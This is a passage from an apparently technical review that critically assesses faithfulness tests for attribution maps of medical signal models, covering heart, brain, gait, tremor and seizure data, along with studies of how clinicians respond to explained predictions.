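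For the randomisation test, Arends and colleagues randomised one atrial fibrillation model layer by layer, starting at the output. Within three steps, the model's AUROC had dropped, as had the correlation with the original maps for every method. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. It fell more slowly for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, and some correlation remained even after full randomisation. Part of what these three methods show must therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat or the structure of the network rather than from anything the model learned.

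The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of an image network and compared maps from a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation before and after. The rank correlation stayed at about 1.00, but a measure of structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. The paper also notes that other researchers have found important shortcomings in the test.

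In the disturbance test, Arends and colleagues replaced the 1% of data points with the highest scores, ran the model again, and repeated this 30 times. They filled each gap by linear interpolation between neighbouring points, with a little noise added. After 30% of the input had been replaced, AUROC was about 0.50 (chance level) for SmoothGrad, about 0.65 for DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input and the plain gradient, about 0.75 for most other methods, and 0.92 for Grad-CAM. The models had started above 0.95, so replacing the points that Grad-CAM ranked highest barely reduced their performance. The paper gives no figure for replacing random points, which would show whether Grad-CAM did better than a random ranking.

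SmoothGrad was therefore the best method on stability and on disturbance, but it failed the randomisation test. These results may have a common cause, because a method can score well on stability and disturbance partly by following the signal instead of the model. For example, a method that ignored the model and always shaded the tallest spike in the heartbeat would produce identical maps for every retrained model, and randomisation would not change them. It would probably also do well in the disturbance test, because destroying the spike would ruin many heart diagnoses. SmoothGrad does not ignore the model entirely, since randomising the weights did change its maps.

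The choice of disturbance may also have helped SmoothGrad. The replacement points included random noise, and gradients measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes, so a gradient map is well suited to finding where that noise most disrupts the prediction.

### Six levels of explanation

Even a faithful heatmap shows little about what the model found in the highlighted region. If a map highlights the T wave, the last bump in the heartbeat, the model could be using its height, its shape or the time before it ends. Arends and colleagues propose six levels of explanation, numbered 0 to 5, and place attribution maps at level 1. The freezing examples below are invented.

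| Level | Name | Example for the heart | Equivalent for freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | Atrial fibrillation: 97% | Freezing: 93% |
| 1 | Localization | Heatmap over one wave of the heartbeat | Half a second of the left ankle signal shaded |
| 2 | Feature modulation | Shortening one interval makes normal rhythm more likely | Removing the trembling lowers the score to 20% |
| 3 | Named features | ST-segment elevation in lead V2 | Trembling at 5 Hz |
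| 4 | Causal reasoning | This elevation, with opposite changes elsewhere, suggests a heart attack | Trembling without a step suggests a blocked attempt to walk |
| 5 | Expert-level explanation | The same finding combined with the patient's history and a forecast | A freeze on turning, as on most mornings before the first dose |

They suggest that counterfactual and prototype explanations could reach levels 2 and 3, but they tested neither.

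The levels rank explanations by how much they tell the reader, not by whether they are true of the model. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) passes attribution scores for brain recordings to a large language model, which writes a report in clinical language. The language model has general medical knowledge and receives only the scores and test results from the detector. It could make a level 1 map look like a level 4 explanation without adding any information about how the detector works.

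### Why masking misleads

Perturbation tests assume that a drop in performance means the model has lost evidence it was using. Performance may also drop because the altered signal is unlike anything in the training data.

The tremor detector from the discussion of integrated gradients squares the gyroscope readings and adds them up, so the highest-scored readings are those at the peaks of each cycle. Suppose the foot trembles at 5 Hz with a peak rotation of 100 degrees per second. Setting the top fifth of the readings to zero makes the signal drop from about 95 to zero in a hundredth of a second, while the real tremor changes by at most about 31 in that time. Real legs do not produce such jumps, so a neural network trained only on real movement could respond to them unpredictably.

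Blanking out a whole stretch of the gyroscope signal leaves it flat, which looks like a foot standing still or a motionless freeze. Masking could then raise the freezing score even though it removed real evidence of freezing.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effect of intervening on the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. By this definition, a masking test is valid only for a model trained on masked inputs.

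The effect of masking can also differ between classes. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) compared five attribution methods and several ways of perturbing the signal on four datasets. Some perturbations worked much better for one class than for another, and those with the best overall results often had the largest gaps between classes. The best choice also varied with the dataset and the network. In a freezing detector, replacing masked segments with zeros might change the prediction for almost any freeze to "no freeze" but leave predictions for ordinary walking unchanged, and an average over both classes would hide this difference.

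### Masking a transformer on wrist data

*HealthCAT* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer to predict whether an adolescent's weight is in a healthy range for their age and sex. The data are a week of wrist accelerometer recordings from each of 206 adolescents in the Pacific Islands. Each time step is one hour, described by how long and how often the person was sedentary, lightly active or more active. The F1 score on the full data was 0.822.

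Their attribution method combines gradients with attention. The score for time step t is

sₜ = Σ over layers of [ αₜ × Σ (∂y/∂hₜ ⊙ hₜ) ]

Here y is the model's score for the predicted class, hₜ is the hidden state (the list of numbers that a layer holds for step t), and αₜ is the step's attention weight, averaged over heads. The inner sum multiplies each number in the hidden state by its gradient and adds the products. The whole formula is gradient times input, applied inside the network and weighted by attention.

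To test the scores, Yu and colleagues set the lowest-scored steps to zero. For comparison, they set the same share of steps, chosen at random, to zero.

| Steps set to zero | F1, keeping the highest-scored steps | F1, keeping random steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| 25% | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| 50% | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| 75% | 0.758 | 0.635 |

The attribution scores are informative, because the transformer did better with the highest-scored hours than with random ones in every comparison, and by a wide margin when 75% of the hours were masked. If F1 is an average over the two groups weighted by size, a program that put every adolescent in the healthier group, 74.3% of the sample, would score about 0.63. At 75% masking, the transformer did no better than that with random hours, but with the highest-scored hours it kept about two thirds of its advantage over such a program.

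The rest of the middle column is odd. Masking the 25% of steps that the method rated least important should have barely changed F1, but F1 fell by 0.094. Then, when masking increased from 50% to 75%, F1 rose by 0.04. Yu and colleagues interpret the recovery as noise filtering, in which heavy masking forces the model to rely on the most informative steps. That might be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain the first drop, since removing noise should have helped at 25% as well.

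The masking problem can explain both. Zeroing a quarter of the hours produces a mixture of real hours and blanks that did not occur in training, so the model's predictions get worse whichever hours are blank. When 75% of the hours are zeroed, the few that remain may dominate the prediction. The meaning of zero also matters, and it is unclear from the paper. Zeros inserted before normalisation represent an hour in which the person was neither active nor sedentary, while zeros inserted afterwards represent an average hour. It is also unclear whether the team retrained the model on the masked data. Retraining would make the unfamiliar blanks less of a concern, but the test would then measure how informative the hours are to a new model.

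The second dataset, of 100 adults in a sleep laboratory, has a similar pattern. F1 fell from 0.808 to 0.720 with a quarter of the steps masked, then to 0.713, then rose to 0.725. When random steps were masked instead, F1 was 0.699, 0.674 and 0.659. Yu and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, but always on the same people, so their significance tests probably overstate how well the results would carry over to other people.

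### Two ways to remove the evidence

One way around the problem is to replace the removed part of the signal with something realistic. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a signal into regions, which for a heartbeat are the waves that cardiologists name, and uses a variant of Shapley values to give each region its share of the prediction. It removes a region by generating a random replacement that joins smoothly with the signal on either side.

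The study compared the method with 12 others and scored each one twice, once replacing regions of the input with realistic generated substitutes and once with a crude fixed filler. The score is the correlation between the importance a method assigns to each region and the change in the model's output when that region is replaced. A negative score means the method tends to assign more importance to regions that affect the output less.

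| Method | Synthetic signals, realistic | Synthetic signals, crude | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.23 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| WindowSHAP, varying windows | −0.27 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and WindowSHAP does the same for stretches of time. On the synthetic signals, the ranking of attribution methods reverses completely with the type of removal. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", because a method that works by inserting crude fillers does well on a test that also inserts them.

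The same objection applies to GRAIL. Either GRAIL or its version that finds its own regions came first on all six datasets with realistic replacements, but neither came first on any with the crude filler. The paper states that GRAIL still wins on real data under the other methods' own type of removal, but its heartbeat results under that removal put GRAIL ahead of some methods and behind others.

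It is also hard to know how realistic the replacements are. Menadjiev and colleagues checked and found that their generator fitted the synthetic signals, where GRAIL's lead was largest, worse than the heartbeats. When they used two other generators that learn more from data, GRAIL's score on the synthetic signals under realistic removal fell from 0.66 to 0.61 with one and 0.43 with the other, while its score under crude removal rose. The 0.43 is probably too low because they ran that generator with a smaller computing budget. The samples were small, with 100 heartbeats and between 20 and 30 signals for each of the other datasets, and every model they explained was a convolutional network.

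Another result shows that a heatmap drawn over a signal attributes a prediction to that signal alone, even when the model also uses other inputs. One model detected a thickened heart muscle from the electrocardiogram and the patient's age and sex. Across 40 examples, age had a larger average effect than any region of the heartbeat, and it had the largest effect in 62.5% of them.

Other researchers deal with blanks in different ways. *TimeSAE* (2026), whose tests include a transformer classifier, switches off learned components of the signal instead of setting readings to zero. *AnchorMoE* (2026) trains a separate evaluator on only the 20% of time steps that a method ranks highest, then measures the evaluator's accuracy. Its training data contains blanks, but it is not the model being explained. Ouyang and colleagues' retraining on three kinds of head movement has the same weakness.

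### Signals with known answers

Synthetic data allow a more direct check, because the engineer decides where the evidence is. *AnchorMoE* generated noisy signals of 128 time steps and four channels, and inserted one or two 16-step patterns that determined the class. It then measured how well each method's scores picked out those patterns. Software such as the Python package *xaitimesynth* (2026) can be used to build tests of this kind.

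The engineer knows where the evidence is, but not which evidence the model used. In one *AnchorMoE* dataset, the whole last channel also has a weak shift that differs between classes, but the answer key doesn't mark it. If a model learned to use the shift, a faithful map would highlight the last channel and score lower for doing so. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer and colleagues (2025) compare such answer keys with disturbance tests. They expect the two methods to agree, since disturbing a feature that truly separates the classes should also affect the model's prediction, and they study cases where the methods disagree.

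A gait laboratory could test attribution maps by adding an artificial 5 Hz tremor to recordings of normal walking. If the detector's score jumps, the tremor must be the cause, and a faithful map should highlight it. This test would use a realistic signal and wouldn't require deleting any data.

### Results on transformers

Ma and Wang ran the largest set of faithfulness tests on transformers for clinical signals. They applied six attribution methods to five large models of brain recordings (EEG), four of them transformers. They masked one electrode at a time and correlated the model's loss of confidence with each method's ranking of the electrodes. A score of 1 means the ranking matched the masking results exactly.

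The results depended heavily on the model. On a task of classifying recordings as normal or abnormal, integrated gradients scored 0.979 for abnormal recordings with the transformer CBraMod but 0.094 with another transformer, BIOT. For normal recordings, it scored −0.350 with BIOT. Grad-CAM was generally the worst method. Ma and Wang attribute this to its origins in convolutional networks, whose feature maps line up with positions in the input. Transformer tokens may not line up this way.

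Occlusion often did well, as expected, because both it and the test mask parts of the input. But it failed on BIOT's normal recordings, scoring −0.412 despite this similarity, so the details of the masking probably affect the score as much as the model does.

The results for timing matter more for a freezing detector. Ma and Wang masked stretches of time in recordings of one type of abnormal discharge. Four methods scored 0.8 on CBraMod, but the recordings had only five stretches to rank, too few for 0.8 to be statistically significant. On EEGPT, a transformer with 15 stretches, occlusion scored 0.686 and integrated gradients only 0.064. Ma and Wang conclude that the methods are generally less faithful about time than about electrodes. They averaged over many recordings and included only correct predictions made with at least 70% confidence, so these figures would give a clinician little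 reassurance about a single doubtful alarm.

Attention did worse than integrated gradients and occlusion in Nguyen and colleagues' study of jet engines. Blanking the 20% of the input with the most attention changed a transformer's forecast of engine life by 13 cycles, compared with about 35 for the other two methods. But the study tested those two methods on a recurrent network, so some of the difference may come from the models. Attention could also rank only time points, not sensors.

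*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tested explanations of transformers that predict what a user of recommendation software will choose next. It scored them with a correlation on which −1 is the best possible result. Integrated gradients scored below −0.9 on two transformers across all datasets. Tracing attention scored −0.746 on one transformer and +0.930 on another with the same data, so its ranking was almost exactly backwards on the second. Combining attention with gradients usually worked well, but on one transformer it became much less reliable when sequences exceeded about 300 steps. A freezing-of-gait window of 128 time steps is well below that length.

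*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) studied the same pulse detector and supports Chen and Nordling's finding that faithfulness did not track heart rate error. Among clips of one person in the same conditions, even the weak link between the share of a map that falls on skin and the accuracy of the pulse wave was absent. Across different recording conditions, the three methods based only on attention scored higher on faithfulness where the error was larger. This can happen because a map can faithfully show that a model is using the wrong part of the video.

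### Whether one score per reading is enough

All these tests assume that a list of scores, one for each reading, can describe what a model does. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the usual methods for computing such scores can't explain how a time-series model behaves overall. Such "global" explanations average over many inputs, as a neurologist's summary of a month of alarms would.

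It sets two conditions. Two models that give the same output for every realistic input must get the same attribution scores. A reading must score zero if it adds no information about the model's output once all the other readings are known.

Methods that look at one reading at a time break the second condition. Suppose each reading equals the previous one plus zero-mean random noise, so x2 = x1 + noise. Model A outputs x2, and model B outputs x2 − 2·x1. Given only x1, the expected output is x1 for A and x1 − 2·x1 = −x1 for B. These have the same size, so x1 gets the same score in both models, although A doesn't use x1.

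Gradient methods can tell A from B but break the first condition. Suppose x2 always equals x1, and model C forecasts x2 + (x2 − x1). The term in brackets is always zero on real data, so C's forecasts are the same as A's. But the gradient of C with respect to x1 is −1, so x1 gets a nonzero score. In experiments with models like A, B and C, integrated gradients gave x1 scores of 0, 0.40 and 0.20 respectively, where the paper's conditions require zero. KernelSHAP gave 0, 0.42 and 0.20.

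Methods that fill gaps with realistic values erred in the other direction. Two of them, FIT and WinIT, gave x1 a score of zero for all three models, including the one that uses it. A third, Dynamask, gave it 0.01. As a remedy, the paper proposes a larger table of scores, indexed by the influencing variable, the affected variable and the delay between them. It offers no method that fills in such a table while meeting both conditions, and describes this as the main open problem.

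The evidence is narrow because it comes from linear models with one variable and two time steps, not from transformers. These models also forecast a value instead of detecting an event. The second condition has a flaw that matters for sensor data. If x2 always equals x1, each reading adds no information once the other is known, so both must score zero even though the forecast depends entirely on them. Ankle readings taken a hundredth of a second apart are often nearly as redundant, so applying the condition strictly would leave much of the map blank.

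Whether model C counts as using x1 also depends on what the reader needs the explanation for. On ordinary data, where the two sensor readings match, C's use of x1 makes no difference, so a neurologist reading a summary of normal walking can ignore it. But if one sensor slips and the readings stop matching, C's forecasts will go wrong in a way that A's will not, so an engineer checking the detector before release would want the map to show x1.

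## Explanations of gait, tremor and wearable models checked against medical knowledge

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model it describes. Many teams that build medical sensor models instead check whether the features highlighted in their own model's explanations fit what is known about the disease. The systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* (2025) covers this kind of work on walking. It includes 31 studies, found by searching four databases for papers published between January 2000 and October 2024.

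Eleven of the 31 studies used SHAP, seven used layer-wise relevance propagation, four used LIME and three used Grad-CAM. The explanations mostly picked out features a gait specialist would expect, such as stride length and joint angles. Only one study measured fidelity, also called faithfulness. The others lost few points for this on the reviewers' quality checklist, where every study scored at least 83.3%.

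The reviewers excluded 32 papers because their models predicted poorly, reasoning that explanations of an inaccurate model reveal little about gait. That is reasonable for a review of biomechanics, but it removes cases where an explanation might have shown what was wrong with the model. The review does not count the studies that asked clinicians to judge the explanations, but it recommends that clinicians take part in such evaluations, which suggests that few have done so.

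### Statistics and two experts

In an early check, *Explaining Machine Learning Models for Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of classifier, including a convolutional network, to recognise gait disorders. They used recordings from 132 patients with various lower-body disorders and 62 healthy people, who walked over plates in the floor that measure the force under each foot. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model to the input, then marked the parts of the force curves that counted towards each prediction.

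Slijepcevic and colleagues checked these marks against a statistical method that tests, at every moment of the step, whether two groups' curves differ by more than chance would explain. Two clinical experts also judged the explanations. The team concluded that the marks show promise in separating the groups statistically and fit clinically relevant features of gait.

However, the statistics describe the patients, not the model that the explanation is supposed to describe. A classifier can ignore a moment at which the groups differ if another moment carries the same information. It can also use two moments in combination when neither differs between the groups by itself. So when the marks and the statistics disagree, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly show how the classifier works.

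*Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis* (Rind, Unglaube and Slijepčević, 2022) presents gaitXplorer, an interactive display that uses Grad-CAM to explain how a model classified the walking patterns of patients with cerebral palsy. Two clinical gait experts reviewed eight patients and marked which relevance scores they trusted and which they found suspicious. Marking a score as suspicious is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on something irrelevant or Grad-CAM misrepresented a sensible model.

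Other checks compare explanations only with the literature. *WaveFoG* trains a freezing detector on recordings from about 185 people and reports that its saliency maps match published descriptions of how freezes begin. It also describes the accelerometers as worn on the wrist, although the Kaggle competition that released the recordings used a sensor on the lower back. The maps seemed medically plausible despite this mistake about the sensor's position, which shows how easily a map can pass this kind of check.

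### When a tremor appears

Neurologists score how large a tremor gets and, separately, how constant it is, so an explanation that showed when the tremor occurred would be useful. Odonga, Powell and colleagues (2026) tried to provide one in *An explainable hierarchical self attention-based approach for tremor detection*. They used recordings of 52 patients at Emory University who wore reflective markers while 14 cameras tracked them through standard tasks, such as holding out their arms or drawing a spiral. These recordings were made in a laboratory, but they raise the same problem as wearable data because they are long traces of movement.

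The model first summarises each four-second stretch with a network of convolutional and recurrent layers, then uses a small transformer to combine the summaries and decide whether a given body part trembled during the recording. The labels came from clinicians' notes. To explain the predictions, the team averaged the transformer's attention weights into one score per stretch and used Grad-CAM on the first network to find the markers that influenced the prediction.

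In one recording of a patient drawing a spiral, the highest weight fell between 24 and 28 seconds, when the tremor was largest. In a recording without tremor, the weights were nearly equal. Among correctly classified recordings, the weights varied more when a tremor was present, but among misclassified recordings there was no significant difference. For a hand tremor, Grad-CAM highlighted markers on the thumb, which moved most. The researchers, some of them from Emory's movement disorders programme, judged these results themselves and report no separate rating by clinicians.

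The evidence for a difference between right and wrong predictions is weak because the team analysed only the parts of the experiment in which the model did well (an F1 of at least 0.80). Those parts contain few errors, and a small sample often fails to show a real difference.

A more serious problem is that the transformer added nothing on average. Its F1 across nine body parts was 0.765, compared with 0.769 for a simple majority vote over the four-second stretches. For tremor that comes and goes, where picking out the right moments should help most, the transformer scored 0.691 on the hands and the vote 0.723, though this comparison rests on 22 recordings of five patients. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about language models, that attention explains little about a task that doesn't need it, applies here too.

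The laboratory already had software that was more transparent than the newer model and more accurate at deciding whether a tremor is present, scoring 0.909 on the same data. The software looks for a narrow peak in the frequency of the movement and applies fixed rules about the peak's position and size. A neurologist can follow those rules without a heatmap because neurologists already describe tremor by its frequency and amplitude. The newer model may still be useful, since the older software doesn't show when an intermittent tremor occurred and its engineers refined it over several years.

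### Components that doctors can name

Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, explain predictions by scoring named parts of the signal. A map of important moments, by contrast, leaves the reader to work out what was important about them. They tested the method on a transformer that detects epileptic seizures from a wrist or ankle wearable. The device records movement, heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The data came from 37 patients at Boston Children's Hospital who had 61 tonic-clonic seizures, which involve stiffening and jerking. The transformer correctly classified 87.8% of the one-minute windows in a test set with equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows.

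The method first splits each signal into components that add back up to the original. Heart rate becomes an average level and a beat-to-beat variation, for example, and movement becomes a steady part, ordinary activity and outliers. There are 11 components in all. Each gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the software lowers the weights as far as it can without changing the model's output much:

loss = average weight + 25 × max(0, change in output − 0.01)

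Removing one component completely lowers the average weight by 1/11, or about 0.09. If the removal changes the output by 0.03, the penalty is 25 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.5, which is more than 0.09, so the component is kept. If the output changes by less than 0.01, there is no penalty and the component is removed. The average of the training data always remains in the signal, so the model never receives a heart rate of zero.

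For seizures, the highest average weights went to movement outliers (0.42), heart rate level (0.34) and skin conductance level (0.26). The researchers, who included members of the hospital's epilepsy division, compared these with the medical literature and found them as expected, because tonic-clonic seizures involve violent movement, a fast heart rate and, after a delay, sweating.

Skin temperature has no established link to seizures in wearable data, but its average level had a weight of 0.13, almost as high as the steady part of the movement signal. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a confounder in this dataset. For example, patients in a monitoring unit may have had a blanket over the wrist. Skin temperature also follows a daily rhythm, and the team paired each seizure with a randomly chosen seizure-free period from the same patient, which may have come from another time of day. Retraining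 the transformer on pairs from the same hour of the day would test that possibility.

The team also tested the explanations on the model. Replacing the highest-weighted component with its training average changed 9.7% of the decisions, and replacing the top six changed 38.2%. Replacing all the components that the method marked as unimportant changed none. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software sets the weights to keep the output nearly unchanged.

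A low weight also doesn't prove that the transformer doesn't use a component. If heart rate and movement are each enough to preserve the output, the software can discard either one. The small set of components it keeps is enough for the prediction, but other sets might work equally well.

Kuschel and colleagues also warn that a researcher who supplies only the expected components will get an expected explanation, so they recommend including components that seem irrelevant. Including temperature was useful here because a method limited to movement and heart rate could not have raised the suspicion.

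Chi and colleagues searched for movement patterns inside their freezing detector without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token's 128 internal numbers as a combination of at most 32 patterns from a learned list of 2,048. They strengthened or weakened one pattern at a time inside the detector and kept those that changed the average freezing probability by at least 0.10. They examined the signals only after this selection. One pattern was strongest just as the acceleration of the last effective step faded and both feet became nearly still.

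The specialists who later recognised eight of the nine patterns were therefore judging patterns already known to affect the detector's output. This is stronger evidence than approval of a heatmap, but the team changed each pattern by up to three times its typical strength, which may have put the detector in states that no real movement produces. The team also trained the detector and the autoencoder on all 23 patients, so the check that patterns recur across patients included only patients used in training.

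### Seventy per cent of the attention on one foot

Explanations may be most useful when they look wrong. In *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, Sadeghsalehi (2025) set out to find how many motion sensors a gait test needs and came to suspect a fault in the data. He used a public dataset, released in 2025, of people walking ten metres, turning and walking back with sensors on the head, lower back and both feet.

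His model, which isn't a transformer, uses a separate convolutional network to turn each sensor's signal into 128 numbers. A single attention step then gives the four sensors weights that add up to 100%, and the model classifies the weighted sum of the four lists. He trained one model for each of four tasks and averaged the sensor weights over the test recordings.

| Task | Head | Lower back | Left foot | Right foot |
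|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or healthy | 32.9% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 52.5% |
| Hip osteoarthritis or healthy | 6.3% | 22.7% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Stroke or healthy | 22.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Parkinson's disease or stroke | 51.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% | 1.5% |

Hip disease and stroke often affect one side of the body, so a clinician would compare the two feet. The models for these conditions gave the left foot almost no attention weight. Attention weights are often poor evidence of what a model uses, but a weight near zero is stronger evidence in this design than in a transformer, because the left foot's signal can't reach the output any other way.

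Sadeghsalehi then checked the paper that describes the dataset, and reports that all 15 hip patients with a recorded side had the disease on the right, and that 47 stroke patients had weakness on the right and two on the left. If so, the models had learned to treat an abnormal right foot as a sign of disease. They could miss a patient with a bad left hip, and their test scores would not show this because the test patients came from the same lopsided group. Engineers could correct this by recruiting more patients with left-sided disease or by adding mirror-image copies of the recordings.

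Those counts are the only confirmation, and they may record handedness rather than the affected side. The stroke figures are divided into right, left and ambidextrous, and "ambidextrous" describes the hand a person prefers, not the side a stroke has weakened. About nine people in ten are right-handed, so 47 out of 49 would be unremarkable. If the hip figures also record handedness, 15 right-handed patients out of 15 would occur by chance about one time in five. Fifteen right hips out of 15 would occur by chance about once in 33,000 if both sides were equally likely and the hospital had not selected patients by side.

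The fourth task also fits the explanation badly. Sadeghsalehi suggests that the model gave the right foot a weight of only 1.5% because it was a confounder for stroke and so did not help separate stroke from Parkinson's disease. But if almost every stroke patient had a weak right leg, the right foot should have been very useful for telling the two apart. The weights may also be due to chance. He trained each model once, and his narrow confidence intervals reflect variation between test recordings, not between training runs. A model that needs only one foot might rely on the right in one run and the left in the next.

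The patient numbers are also a concern, because the four groups add up to 307 people in a dataset of 260, and the hip test included only two patients with the disease. Researchers could settle whether the flaw is real by reading each patient's affected side from the records, training each model several times, and retraining after swapping the left and right feet for half the patients. Until they do, the flaw remains a reasonable suspicion based on an attention map.

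The Parkinson's model also gave the right foot far more weight than the left, but Sadeghsalehi described the combination of head and right foot as a plausible match for the disease, which affects both posture and walking. That model detected only a third of the Parkinson's cases in the test. The same imbalance was treated as a warning sign when it contradicted medical knowledge, but as a promising finding when someone could think of a medical reason for it.

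### When two explanations disagree

Recognizing a strange explanation requires an expert who knows what a normal one looks like. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025) propose an automatic warning in *Motion2Meaning*. They explain each prediction in two ways and treat a large disagreement between the explanations as a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

The data came from force sensors under the feet of 93 people with Parkinson's disease and 73 healthy people. A convolutional network received ten-second windows of the total force under the left foot and classified each as healthy or as stage 2, 2.5 or 3 on the Hoehn and Yahr severity scale. It classified 89% of the test windows correctly. For each prediction, the team computed a Grad-CAM map and a relevance propagation map, rescaled both to the same range, and marked the time steps where they differed by more than 0.5. The discrepancy score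 is the share of the window that was marked.

The average score was 7.45% for wrong predictions and 1.56% for correct ones in the paper's abstract, but 7.56% and 1.45% in its results section. These are percentages of time, not of cases, so in an average wrong case the two maps differed sharply for about 0.75 seconds out of ten, compared with about 0.15 seconds in an average correct one.

This result is promising because it makes use of a known defect, the poor agreement between attribution methods that Arends and colleagues found on electrocardiograms. If the methods disagree more when the model is wrong, comparing their maps gives information about errors that neither map gives alone.

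The evidence is thin, however. The comparison used 30 windows, of which the model got six wrong. If five of the six had looked just like correct predictions, a single window scoring 38% would have produced the reported average. The averages also don't show how many errors a given cut-off would catch or how many correct predictions it would flag.

The model's own confidence might identify wrong predictions as well as the discrepancy does. In the two cases that Nguyen, Do and colleagues show, the correct prediction had a probability of 0.82 and a discrepancy of 0.8%, and the wrong one had a probability of 0.46 and a discrepancy of 6.5%. A probability of 0.46 is reason enough for doubt and needs no extra computation. Weak evidence may cause both the low confidence and the high discrepancy. Rescaling stretches every map to the full range, so when the evidence is weak, small random differences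 between the maps could become large ones. A fair test would measure whether discrepancy finds errors among the model's confident predictions.

The system then gave the prediction, the discrepancy score and some gait measurements for the cases to a large language model, which decided whether to keep the diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout corrected two of the six errors but made one correct prediction wrong. GPT-4o corrected one error and made no new ones. Both raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 25. The team did not run the language models without the discrepancy score, so the extra correct answer can't be attributed to the score.

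No clinician took part, although the system is meant to let clinicians contest a diagnosis. The team scored the language models' written reasons with readability formulas and checked whether the numbers in them matched the input. About a quarter did not, so a neurologist would need to check the figures against the recording, which is work the explanations were meant to save.

### When a good explanation should look bad

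An explanation that makes medical sense can still mislead, as the seizure detector shows. Kuschel and colleagues give the explanation for a false alarm in which a patient's heart rate rose from 95 to 112 beats a minute and the wearable recorded two bursts of movement. The most heavily weighted components included the heart rate level, its variation and the movement outliers, which also mattered in a seizure that the model detected correctly. A doctor would find both explanations reasonable. The explanation for the false alarm may be entirely faithful to the model, because a person who is exercising or upset can resemble a person having a seizure. But it helps the doctor understand the mistake only if she already knows the alarm was false.

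A faithful explanation of a flawed detector should look wrong to a clinician, as with the rattling ankle strap, and lower the trust that *FM-FoG* (2025) aims to build with explanations. Studies that count agreement with medical knowledge as success therefore favor methods that hide such flaws, especially those that produce the expected explanation regardless of what the model does.

An experiment could separate an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility to specialists. Researchers could add a faint artificial 20 Hz vibration to every freeze in the training recordings, train a detector on them, and confirm that the vibration alone triggers the alarm on normal walking. They could then ask specialists who don't know about the vibration to rate explanations of the detector's predictions. A faithful method would highlight the vibration and get poor ratings, while a method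 that highlighted trembling legs would get good ratings even though the trembling had little effect on the alarm.

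## Experiments in which clinicians saw explained sensor predictions

Specialists can approve of an explanation without changing what they do, so a few teams have recorded how clinicians respond to explained predictions from heart, brain or movement signals. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study has to compare clinicians who see only a prediction with clinicians who see the same prediction and its explanation. If the comparison group has no AI, any improvement may come from the prediction alone, because a doctor who copies a correct answer will be correct with or without an explanation.

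### Heart signals

Riek and colleagues (2024) showed three clinicians 100 electrocardiograms from patients with chest pain, overlaid with saliency maps from a convolutional network that detects a blocked heart artery. The clinicians rated the maps' helpfulness at an average of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is only slightly favourable. The ratings don't measure whether the maps changed any diagnosis. They also cover only one method of producing the maps, and another might have received a quite different rating, since Arends and colleagues found that different families of attribution methods produce poorly correlated maps of the same heartbeat.

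Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Painting the Black Box White*, collected diagnoses as well as ratings. They recruited 25 residents and 19 specialists in cardiology at the University Hospital of Siena. Each participant read 20 electrocardiograms online, with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, and a cardiologist had written its explanations. The explanation for atrial fibrillation, for example, was based on missing P waves (the small bump before each beat) and an irregular rhythm. The advice was right in 14 of the 20 cases, and eight of the explanations were wrong or not fully relevant.

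All the readers gave a diagnosis after seeing the system's advice, then read the explanation and could revise their answer. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the explanation on diagnoses. It doesn't isolate the effect on trust, because the researchers asked about trust only at the start and at the end, after the readers had seen both the advice and the explanations.

Trust rose significantly among the less experienced readers but not among the experts. Readers who thought the explanations were good tended to finish with more trust (a correlation of 0.71), but their opinion of the explanations was only weakly related to their trust at the start (0.27). In a 2022 paper on the same experiment, also called *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues suggested that the explanations were probably the main reason trust rose. The 2023 paper calls them an important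 contributing factor. Both claims are conjectures, because the simulated system was right more often than the readers were on their own, which could have raised their trust without any explanation. Readers who had come to like the system may also have rated everything about it more highly.

The order of the cases may also have helped the less experienced readers come to trust the system more. To avoid putting readers off, the team made sure that the first five cases had correct advice and correct explanations. But in the other 15, the advice was right nine times (60%) and eight explanations, more than half, were faulty.

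The readers seem to have had trouble spotting the faulty explanations, which they rated almost as highly as the correct ones (effect size 0.06, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation). They were also about as likely to change their diagnosis after a faulty explanation as after a correct one (effect size 0.07). In the 2022 analysis of the same experiment, this second effect was 0.33. Neither figure was statistically significant, and such a large difference between the two analyses suggests that the estimate is unstable.

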